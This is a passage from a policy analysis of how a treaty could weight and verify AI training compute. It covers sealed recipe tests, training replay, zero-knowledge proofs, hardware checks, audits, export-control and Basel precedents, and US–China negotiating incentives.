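To keep the error within the factor of 1.5 that the ozone treaty has tolerated, a test that stops at 10²⁴ FLOP must measure the exponent to within about 0.09, which might be achievable. Running both recipes at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,100 H100 chips for a month, if the chips reach 40% of their top speed. Adding a pair of runs at 10²⁵ FLOP would bring the total to more than 20,000 chips.

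The table is valid only if the curves keep their shape, which fitting cannot guarantee. A method that starts to help only above 10²⁵ FLOP would not show up in smaller runs. This would be less of a problem under a treaty with a lower limit, because the facility could run both recipes close to the size that the treaty restricts.

### Methods that never enter the facility

The sealed test measures only the recipe the developer brings. If the developer has left out a method, or finds a better one a month later, the result is still correct for the hashed recipe but not for the model the developer is about to train. The whole procedure therefore depends on step 7, the comparison with the real run.

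That step would be awkward for honest companies too, because researchers change their training recipes all the time and testing every change would be impractical. The regulator could allow small changes between yearly tests, but someone would have to decide which changes count as small.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap, because it hardly affects pretraining loss and the sealed test would miss most of its effect. The facility could train models with reinforcement learning and then benchmark them, but the training tasks are trade secrets too, and many need web access or other software that a sealed building would have to simulate. Converting the benchmark scores into compute would also bring back the uncertain slope k, which can change the answer by more than any error in the test. For now, the procedure could at best check the part of the multiplier that comes from pretraining.

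### Replaying parts of a training run

The best-known idea for step 7 is Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a full record of the run, including its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show that the recorded run produced them. Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build a large untracked stock.

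With Dami Choi and David Duvenaud, he then worked on "proofs of training data", which are meant to convince a checker that a given set of data produced a given model. The checker can rerun short stretches of the training and see whether they lead from one saved version to the next. A model also does unusually well for a while on text it has just seen, and the checker can test for this. In the team's experiments, these checks caught every attack known from earlier research. But the checker needs access to the data, so a secretive developer would accept these checks only inside something like the sealed facility.

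An inspector can catch a false training record by rerunning a small sample of the run. If the inspector divides the record into 10,000 segments and 1% of them are false, rerunning 300 at random takes about 3% of the original compute and has a 95% chance of including at least one false segment.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, classify replay as a method that takes little compute but provides statistical evidence rather than a cryptographic guarantee. They also describe a variant in which several providers run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement, which works as long as at least one provider is honest. Both methods need repeated runs to match, but chips can produce slightly different results each time, so researchers have developed ways to remove the differences.

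A successful replay would confirm how much compute the real run took and that the run followed the committed recipe. The sealed test would still be necessary, because the replay wouldn't show how well the reference recipe would have done.

### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For AI, the developer first fixes the model's weights with a commitment, which works much like a hash. It then translates the computation into a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all, without revealing those numbers. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computation.

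Liang and colleagues use such proofs to audit a model's loss. The auditor chooses the measure and an acceptable range, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then picks the text. The developer proves what loss the model reached. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a passage of 512 tokens, producing the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. At that rate, a test on a million tokens would take one chip about three days. (The timing covers the main operations of the model, not quite all of them.)

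Proofs are already feasible for larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a given reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic and its academic partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One H100 could prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to verify.

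Proving a reply took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That is too much computation for every customer's question but practical for occasional audits. If a loss test ran at the same speed, a million tokens would take about two and a half hours. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

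Proving how a model was trained is much harder. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. If pretraining had the same overhead, proving a one-week run would take the same hardware about 19 years. According to Liang and colleagues, an earlier system called Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove one training step on VGG-11, a small image-recognition network.

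Much of the overhead comes from arithmetic. AI chips are fast because they work with short, imprecise numbers, while a proof has to account for every intermediate value in exact whole-number arithmetic. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory, so a single chip must process the layers one at a time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that training is long and often random, and that each step depends on the last.

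A zero-knowledge proof could therefore replace the loss measurement in step 5 of the sealed test, at least for fairly small models. It couldn't yet replace the training runs in step 4. Proving a loss of 1.89 doesn't show whether the developer used 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP to reach it, and the multiplier depends on the amount of compute used.

Rounding could distort even the loss measurement. Liang and colleagues' proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers on a fixed scale, which may have a slightly different loss from the original. With the invented reference curve used earlier, a difference of 0.01 in the loss changed a run's effective compute from 10 units to 13. Some of the error would cancel if the facility rounded both recipes' models the same way, but some recipes probably tolerate rounding better than others.

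The proof software also needs checking. FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal specification and working code, and Pogorelec reports that its developers don't promise that the three match, so someone has to compare them by hand. A government that suspected a hidden flaw would want its own experts to do that.

### A building and chips that both sides trust

The sealed facility could also protect the recipe with ordinary computing inside secure hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes four approaches:

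- Confidential computing is already a feature of the newest AI chips. The developer supplies a model, the evaluator supplies a test, and both can read the program that combines them, but each side learns only the final result.
- Power meters and network monitors that detect tampering could be added to existing machines. They can report how hard a chip is working and what it communicates with, but not what it is calculating.
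- Future chips could have checks built into the paths that code and data take. They could then confirm any property of a computation, or even enforce a rule, without exposing secrets.
- Rival governments could build and guard a neutral data centre together.

Confidential computing fits the test best and would cost little extra, but the Board doubts that it would be secure against every state's intelligence services. Meters would help confirm the amount of compute but would do almost nothing to check the multiplier. Future chips could do much more, but the Board expects sophisticated on-chip checks to take a few years to develop and install widely enough. The neutral data centre looks the most promising for rivals because it depends less on the security of one manufacturer's chip design, though it would still need hardware that both sides had inspected for hidden access.

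Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to build verification into hardware and make it good enough for use between states. The Board heard estimates as low as tens of millions of dollars and two years to production at scale, while other experts thought it was impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the most feasible ones mainly provide monitoring or administrative enforcement. On-chip metering and proofs of training, which a treaty would need most, are still in research and development.

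The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that the US government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes, shared hardware for testing, and a "fully verifiable data center". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to monitor a cluster's inputs and outputs without a processor that both sides trust. It describes AI verification as a recently emerged research field.

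Surveys of the field mostly concern whether someone is using too much compute or using it for a forbidden purpose. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checks on large-scale AI development and use. Their examples include a rule that states may deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers agreements that set a threshold in FLOP or FLOP per second. It considers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

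These methods could still support a weighted limit, because a regulator needs the raw compute before applying any multiplier. Developers often repeat operations during training to save memory, so the rules for measuring raw compute would have to specify, for instance, whether a repeated operation counts once or twice.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that concrete proposals make discussion of international agreements more useful, but warns that they could help people evade the rules. For the sealed test, the parties would have to publish enough about the measurement program for others to trust it, but they could keep the facility's security arrangements private.

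### What a 6 per cent audit error covers

Dean and Larsen give the most specific estimate of how accurately auditors could check an AI company's computing. They think auditors could limit the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to mislead them. This estimate assumes safeguards beyond Dean and Larsen's basic method, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown.

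An auditor would check how a company divides its chip time between capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

Such a sample would usually reveal large mistakes. If 10% of the compute in that category were misclassified, 30 draws would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were, the chance would be about 45%.

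Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures into the safety frameworks that California requires, and later into financial reports or another channel with real penalties for false statements. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on AI research, even one that doesn't mention compute, needs disclosures like these, because a rule is hard to enforce on chips that nobody monitors.

An error of 6% would be tolerable for a limit on shares of compute. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities work could be using 26%. That is nearly a third more than it reported, but far below the 66% in the example without a limit. The estimate hasn't been tested in a real audit, and Dean and Larsen, who published the proposal quickly, say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

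The 6% doesn't cover algorithmic efficiency. Two companies could pass the audit with the same number of chip-hours on capabilities work, even if one had a training method five times as efficient. To apply a weighted limit, the regulator would have to multiply the audited compute by an efficiency multiplier that the audit doesn't provide. If the compute figure were 6% too low and the multiplier too low by a factor of 1.5, the combined error would be a factor of about 1.6. Nearly all of that error would come from the multiplier, so auditing the chips more accurately would hardly help.

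### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

The outside group METR has already examined one company's confidential evidence of how fast its AI is improving, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's list of what it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and interviews with staff.

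Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access lasted from 12 August to 29 October and went beyond what METR had expected. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

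This conclusion is stronger than the public evidence supports. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR therefore relied on other evidence too, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found particularly informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material, and it was able to publish its main conclusions about risk. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement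 "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

The case also shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on a company's own summary. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it emphasized that the speedup was below 2 rather than how close to 2 it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models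 was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Reports of the result left out much of its uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by stating that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A treaty would have to use the whole range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, which becomes much wider when converted to an efficiency multiplier. If a company's efficiency used to improve sixfold a year, for example, it would improve about 10-fold a year at 1.3 times the old speed, 36-fold at twice the speed, and 216-fold at three times the speed. This example is only illustrative, because METR measured progress in capability, not efficiency.

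Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, could decline individual requests, and faced no limit that depended on the result. With a computing allowance at stake, it would have had more reason to refuse, and its competitors more reason to doubt a favourable result. The sealed test would improve on this in one respect, because the parties would agree on the method beforehand and anyone could examine the measurement program. Outsiders would still have to trust the people in the building, but not their interpretation of ambiguous evidence.

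## Whether rival states could agree on a weight: incentives and two precedents

Even if inspectors could measure every efficiency multiplier exactly, governments would still have to agree on the unit, and the choice would help some of them and hurt others. States have agreed on weights before, for exported computers and for bank loans, but in both cases they had less to lose.

### Who gains from which unit

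In an invented example, one state has chips for 400 units of raw compute a year and uses the reference recipe, so its multiplier is 1. Its rival has chips for only 100 units but a multiplier of 3.

| Rule | Effective compute, chip-rich state | Effective compute, efficient state |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 400 | 300 |
| Each may use 80 units of raw compute | 80 | 240 |
| Each may use 120 units of effective compute | 120 | 120 |
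| Each halves its own raw compute | 200 | 150 |
| Each halves its own effective compute | 200 | 150 |

The efficient state prefers a common ceiling in raw FLOP, which removes its rival's advantage in chips but preserves its own in efficiency. The chip-rich state prefers a unit that adjusts for efficiency.

The last two rows are identical because a constant multiplier cancels out when each state cuts by a percentage of its own past level. Many of the ozone treaty's limits work this way, which gave countries less reason to fight over ODPs. But efficiency multipliers keep rising. If the efficient state's multiplier doubles to 6, a limit of 150 effective units allows it only 25 units of raw compute. A raw limit would still allow it 50, now equal to 300 effective units. So the state whose algorithms improve faster has reason to prefer raw FLOP even under percentage cuts.

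States would also argue over the reference recipe. In the extended version of Davidson's example, the new recipe has a multiplier of 2.5 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and 4.6 in a run of 10²⁶. An annex that listed 4.6 would overcount the smaller run by 84%, which would penalize a state without enough chips for the larger one. Listing 2.5 would undercount the larger run and favor the state with more chips.

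Even the language of the test text would affect how much compute each country is allowed. Suppose American recipes have a multiplier of 6 on English text and 4 on Chinese text, while Chinese recipes have 4 on English and 5 on Chinese (these numbers are again invented). With a limit of 120 effective units, the English test allows the United States 20 raw units and China 30, while the Chinese test allows the United States 30 and China 24. Each government would argue for the test on which its own companies do worse.

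### The United States and China

The United States has the advantage in chips. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called second-tier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and guessed the country was "many years behind". He has an interest in saying so because it makes the export controls look effective.

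The evidence on algorithms is weaker because nobody outside the companies can compare their latest methods. American companies probably lead in algorithms too. Lifland and colleagues expect that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

A state that leads in both chips and algorithms has different preferences from either state in the table. Suppose the United States has four times China's chips and algorithms 1.5 times as efficient. With no limit, its effective compute is six times China's. Equal percentage cuts would preserve that lead, a common ceiling on raw compute would shrink it to 1.5 times, and a common ceiling on effective compute would remove it. The United States should therefore prefer percentage cuts, and China should prefer a ceiling on effective compute, the hardest unit to check.

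Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, which rules out equal percentage cuts. President Trump, by contrast, has resisted a slowdown because he thinks it would help China catch up, Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* for the Associated Press.

The two countries' positions could also reverse. Companies that are short of chips gain more from methods that save compute, so the export controls may push Chinese developers towards better algorithms. If Chinese recipes became twice as efficient as American ones, a shared ceiling on raw compute would allow China twice as much effective compute as the United States, and Washington would presumably start to favour a weighted unit. China could also catch up in chips while staying behind in algorithms. A treaty meant to last ten years would have to suit both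 sides even after changes like these.

Theft also complicates the choice. Under a weighted limit, a country that stole a better training method would have to declare a higher multiplier and use fewer chips, so it would have a strong incentive to hide the theft.

The ozone negotiators dealt with unequal stakes without changing the weights. Developing countries with low consumption per head got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for much of their conversion. The treaty also restricted trade in the controlled gases with countries that stayed out. China joined in 1991. AI negotiators could similarly give a state a later deadline or a higher ceiling without changing its multiplier. Under Salib's proposal, the United States would likewise threaten to throttle trade unless China agreed to mutual limits. But money can pay for a new refrigerator factory more easily than it can make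 up for falling behind a military rival.

### How states rated computers for export

Governments have already agreed on formulas for weighting computers. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which in 1991 adopted a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). The calculation started with each processor's speed in millions of operations per second (R) and adjusted it for word length (WL), the number of bits in the numbers it worked with:

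TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

A 64-bit processor kept its full speed and a 32-bit processor kept two-thirds of it. The formula then added the processors together, with a discount for each one after the first:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ

For processors with separate memories and fast connections, C was 0.75 up to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. A thousand identical processors therefore counted as about 353. Slower connections lowered the total further.

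Governments had to keep raising the limits as ordinary computers got faster. In 1996 the United States set the limit at 7,000 for sales to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. The limit rose to 12,300 by 1999 and 190,000 by 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer launched in 1999, was fast enough to fall under some of the controls, and Apple advertised the fact. Congress had meanwhile required a 180-day delay before each increase took effect, which it later cut to 60 days.

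A more basic problem was that a buyer could link many uncontrolled machines into a powerful cluster, and the CTP formula discounted the performance of the largest clusters the most. In December 2000, Congress's auditors called the control system ineffective, largely for this reason.

By then CoCom had given way to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a wider group of exporting states. Its members agreed on a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the United States adopted in 2006. The new measure was simpler to calculate and aimed at specialised supercomputers more than at clusters of ordinary processors:

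APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is now the number of 64-bit floating-point operations a processor can perform per second, in trillions. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which works on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other. The score is in weighted teraflops, and the first limit was 0.75. A vector machine rated at 1 trillion operations per second exceeded it with a score of 0.9, but an ordinary cluster twice as fast scored only 0.6. Vector machines tended to reach a larger share of their rated speed on scientific problems, but the exactly threefold difference in weight looks more like a convention than a measurement.

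The limit rose again, to 29 weighted teraflops in 2018 and later to 70. By then the formula was also a poor measure of AI performance, because AI chips do most of their work with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and APP counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. An Nvidia H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second but only about 67 trillion 64-bit ones, so its APP is only about 20 weighted teraflops. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, even if it is very good at training AI.

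In October 2022 the United States introduced another measure for AI chips, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits used in each operation. An A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. The original rule also required fast connections between chips, so Nvidia soon sold China a version of the A100 with slower connections and the same arithmetic speed. A year later the government dropped the connection test. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but Chinese companies can buy it under licence.

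These formulas show that governments can agree on rough weights and replace them when they stop working. Manufacturers publish most of the data, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the states were coordinating their exports. No member of Wassenaar had to limit its own computers, and each government decided its own licences. A wrong weight might make a manufacturer lose some sales, or let a buyer get a machine it shouldn't have, but it wouldn't leave one member with less computing than another. China was the most important buyer under the later rules, and it is not a member.

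### Banks that calculated their own weights

Bank regulation is a closer precedent for the problem of secret multipliers. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, agreed that this capital should be at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Each type of loan had a fixed weight, such as 50% for a home mortgage and 100% for a loan to a company. Mortgages worth $100 million therefore counted as $50 million and required $4 million of capital.

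The fixed weights were easy to check but crude. A loan to a safe multinational counted the same as one to a struggling shop, so a bank could take more risk and earn more interest without needing more capital. In 2004 the committee let large banks estimate the risks with their own models, subject to supervisors' approval. A lower weight let a bank do more business, so banks had an incentive to keep their estimates low, as an AI developer would under a weighted limit.

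In 2013 the committee published the results of a test in which 32 banks rated the same hypothetical loans. Differences in their models could move a bank's reported capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points from a benchmark of 10%, though most banks were within 1 point. Some of the disagreement was probably honest, since banks have different experience of defaults, but investors could no longer tell whether a bank with a better ratio was safer or just used a model that gave lower estimates of risk.

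The regulators' answer, agreed in 2017, was a floor:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of the bank's own figure and 72.5% of the standard calculation

If the standard calculation gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $55 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion, or 72.5% of the standard figure. At a capital requirement of 8%, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.4 billion. The floor applies to the bank's total, so its models can still give some loans very low weights. The 72.5% figure was a political compromise, reportedly between American negotiators, who wanted about 75%, and France, which held out for 70%. The phase-in has been slow, and the EU is not scheduled to apply the full figure until 2030.

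An AI treaty could copy this by setting a standard multiplier, say 6, and letting a company prove that its own is lower. The company's multiplier would never be counted as less than 72.5% of the standard, or 4.35. A company whose true multiplier was 6 could then exceed the limit by at most 38%, however much it lied. That is within the factor of 1.5 that parties to the ozone treaty have tolerated. A company whose true multiplier was 3 would lose 31% of the raw compute it was entitled to.

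The floor works only if the standard is about right. If the company's true multiplier were 20, it could still claim 4.35 and train a model with 4.6 times the permitted effective compute. Bank regulators can check a bank's risk model against decades of data on which borrowers defaulted. But an AI regulator would have to train a model with the old recipe to observe how much compute that recipe needed.

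Governments also want their own banks to be sound, because taxpayers may have to rescue them. By contrast, a government would gain an advantage over its rivals if its AI companies understated their multipliers, and it might help them do so. China has been a member of the Basel Committee since 2009, so it and the United States already help negotiate one system of weights. But the committee's standards have no legal force in a country until it adopts them, and neither country relies on them for its security.

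### Where talks stand in December 2026

No government is known to have proposed a weighted unit for AI compute, and the agreements that the United States and China have announced do not limit compute in any unit.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). This open letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter says these technical and governance tools don't exist yet, and its statement doesn't suggest a unit or a limit.

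In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development, and leaders of other large AI companies supported the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). China's foreign ministry dismissed such calls the same month, arguing that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*).

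When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls had stayed out of the preparatory talks. A limit on compute would be hard to discuss without discussing export controls, because they affect how much compute China has.

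Four days after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls during training and use, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by independent board members. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

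Bessent said in November that he expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He did not commit to slowing development. Trump told CBS that he did not mind "guardrails" but did not want rules that left the United States far behind China.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for better coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. That promise is important, but it does not cover how capable a model may be. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit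 in Miami.

Researchers are further along than the governments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), on what the US and China could verify about each other's AI. The scholars look at how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that an outsider can check through oversight, technical proofs or the computing infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

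### What rivals might accept instead of a weight

A low limit in raw FLOP requires the least agreement about algorithms. If the limit is a tenth of the level that seems dangerous, the parties need to agree only that nobody's algorithms make compute more than 10 times as effective. They don't need to know whether the multiplier is 3 or 6, and neither side has to reveal its methods. But as the multipliers rise, the safety margin shrinks, and the state with the best secret methods would be the first able to reach that level without exceeding the limit.

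Both sides would also have to give up a lot. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop their companies from training new frontier models. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Governments would probably accept such a limit only after a serious accident, or if both were convinced that the next models were too dangerous to build.

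A cap on research compute, such as Dean and Larsen's, would let companies keep serving customers. Rival states would find it hard to agree on whether to cap research as a share of compute or as an amount. If the United States had 400 units of compute and China had 100, a 20% cap would allow the United States 80 units of research and China 20. China would have good reason to see that as permanent second place. A common ceiling of 80 units would let China put 80% of its compute into research, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. Negotiators might settle on a number in between, and they could argue about it openly, without disguising the argument as a technical dispute over multipliers. They would still need weights for different chips, but export officials already calculate those.

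Lifland and colleagues also describe a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. They see it as a stopgap until something more flexible is ready. A full pause needs no weights, for the same reason that ODPs stop mattering once the limit on a gas reaches zero.

In the long run, they would prefer a maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which would still add up to about 11% over a year. They admit that such estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them. Rival governments would have even more trouble agreeing on an estimate, since each would suspect the other's assessors.

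A capability trigger avoids most of the arithmetic. The parties would name a few dangerous abilities and agree what to do when a model shows one of them. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact along these lines, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and argues that it would not require the two countries to trust each other. A capability trigger also fits the current talks best, because the governments have already agreed to report serious incidents to each other and expect to compare their testing methods.

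The two sides would still have to decide who stops when a model reaches the trigger. Suppose American models are nine months ahead. If each country stops only when its own models reach the trigger, the United States has to wait while China catches up, which is what Trump says he wants to avoid. If the first model to reach it stops both countries, China stays nine months behind throughout the pause. A compromise might let China continue for part of the nine months, much as the ozone treaty gave developing countries extra time. Both governments would then need a reliable estimate of the gap between their models, and each would have a reason to misstate it.
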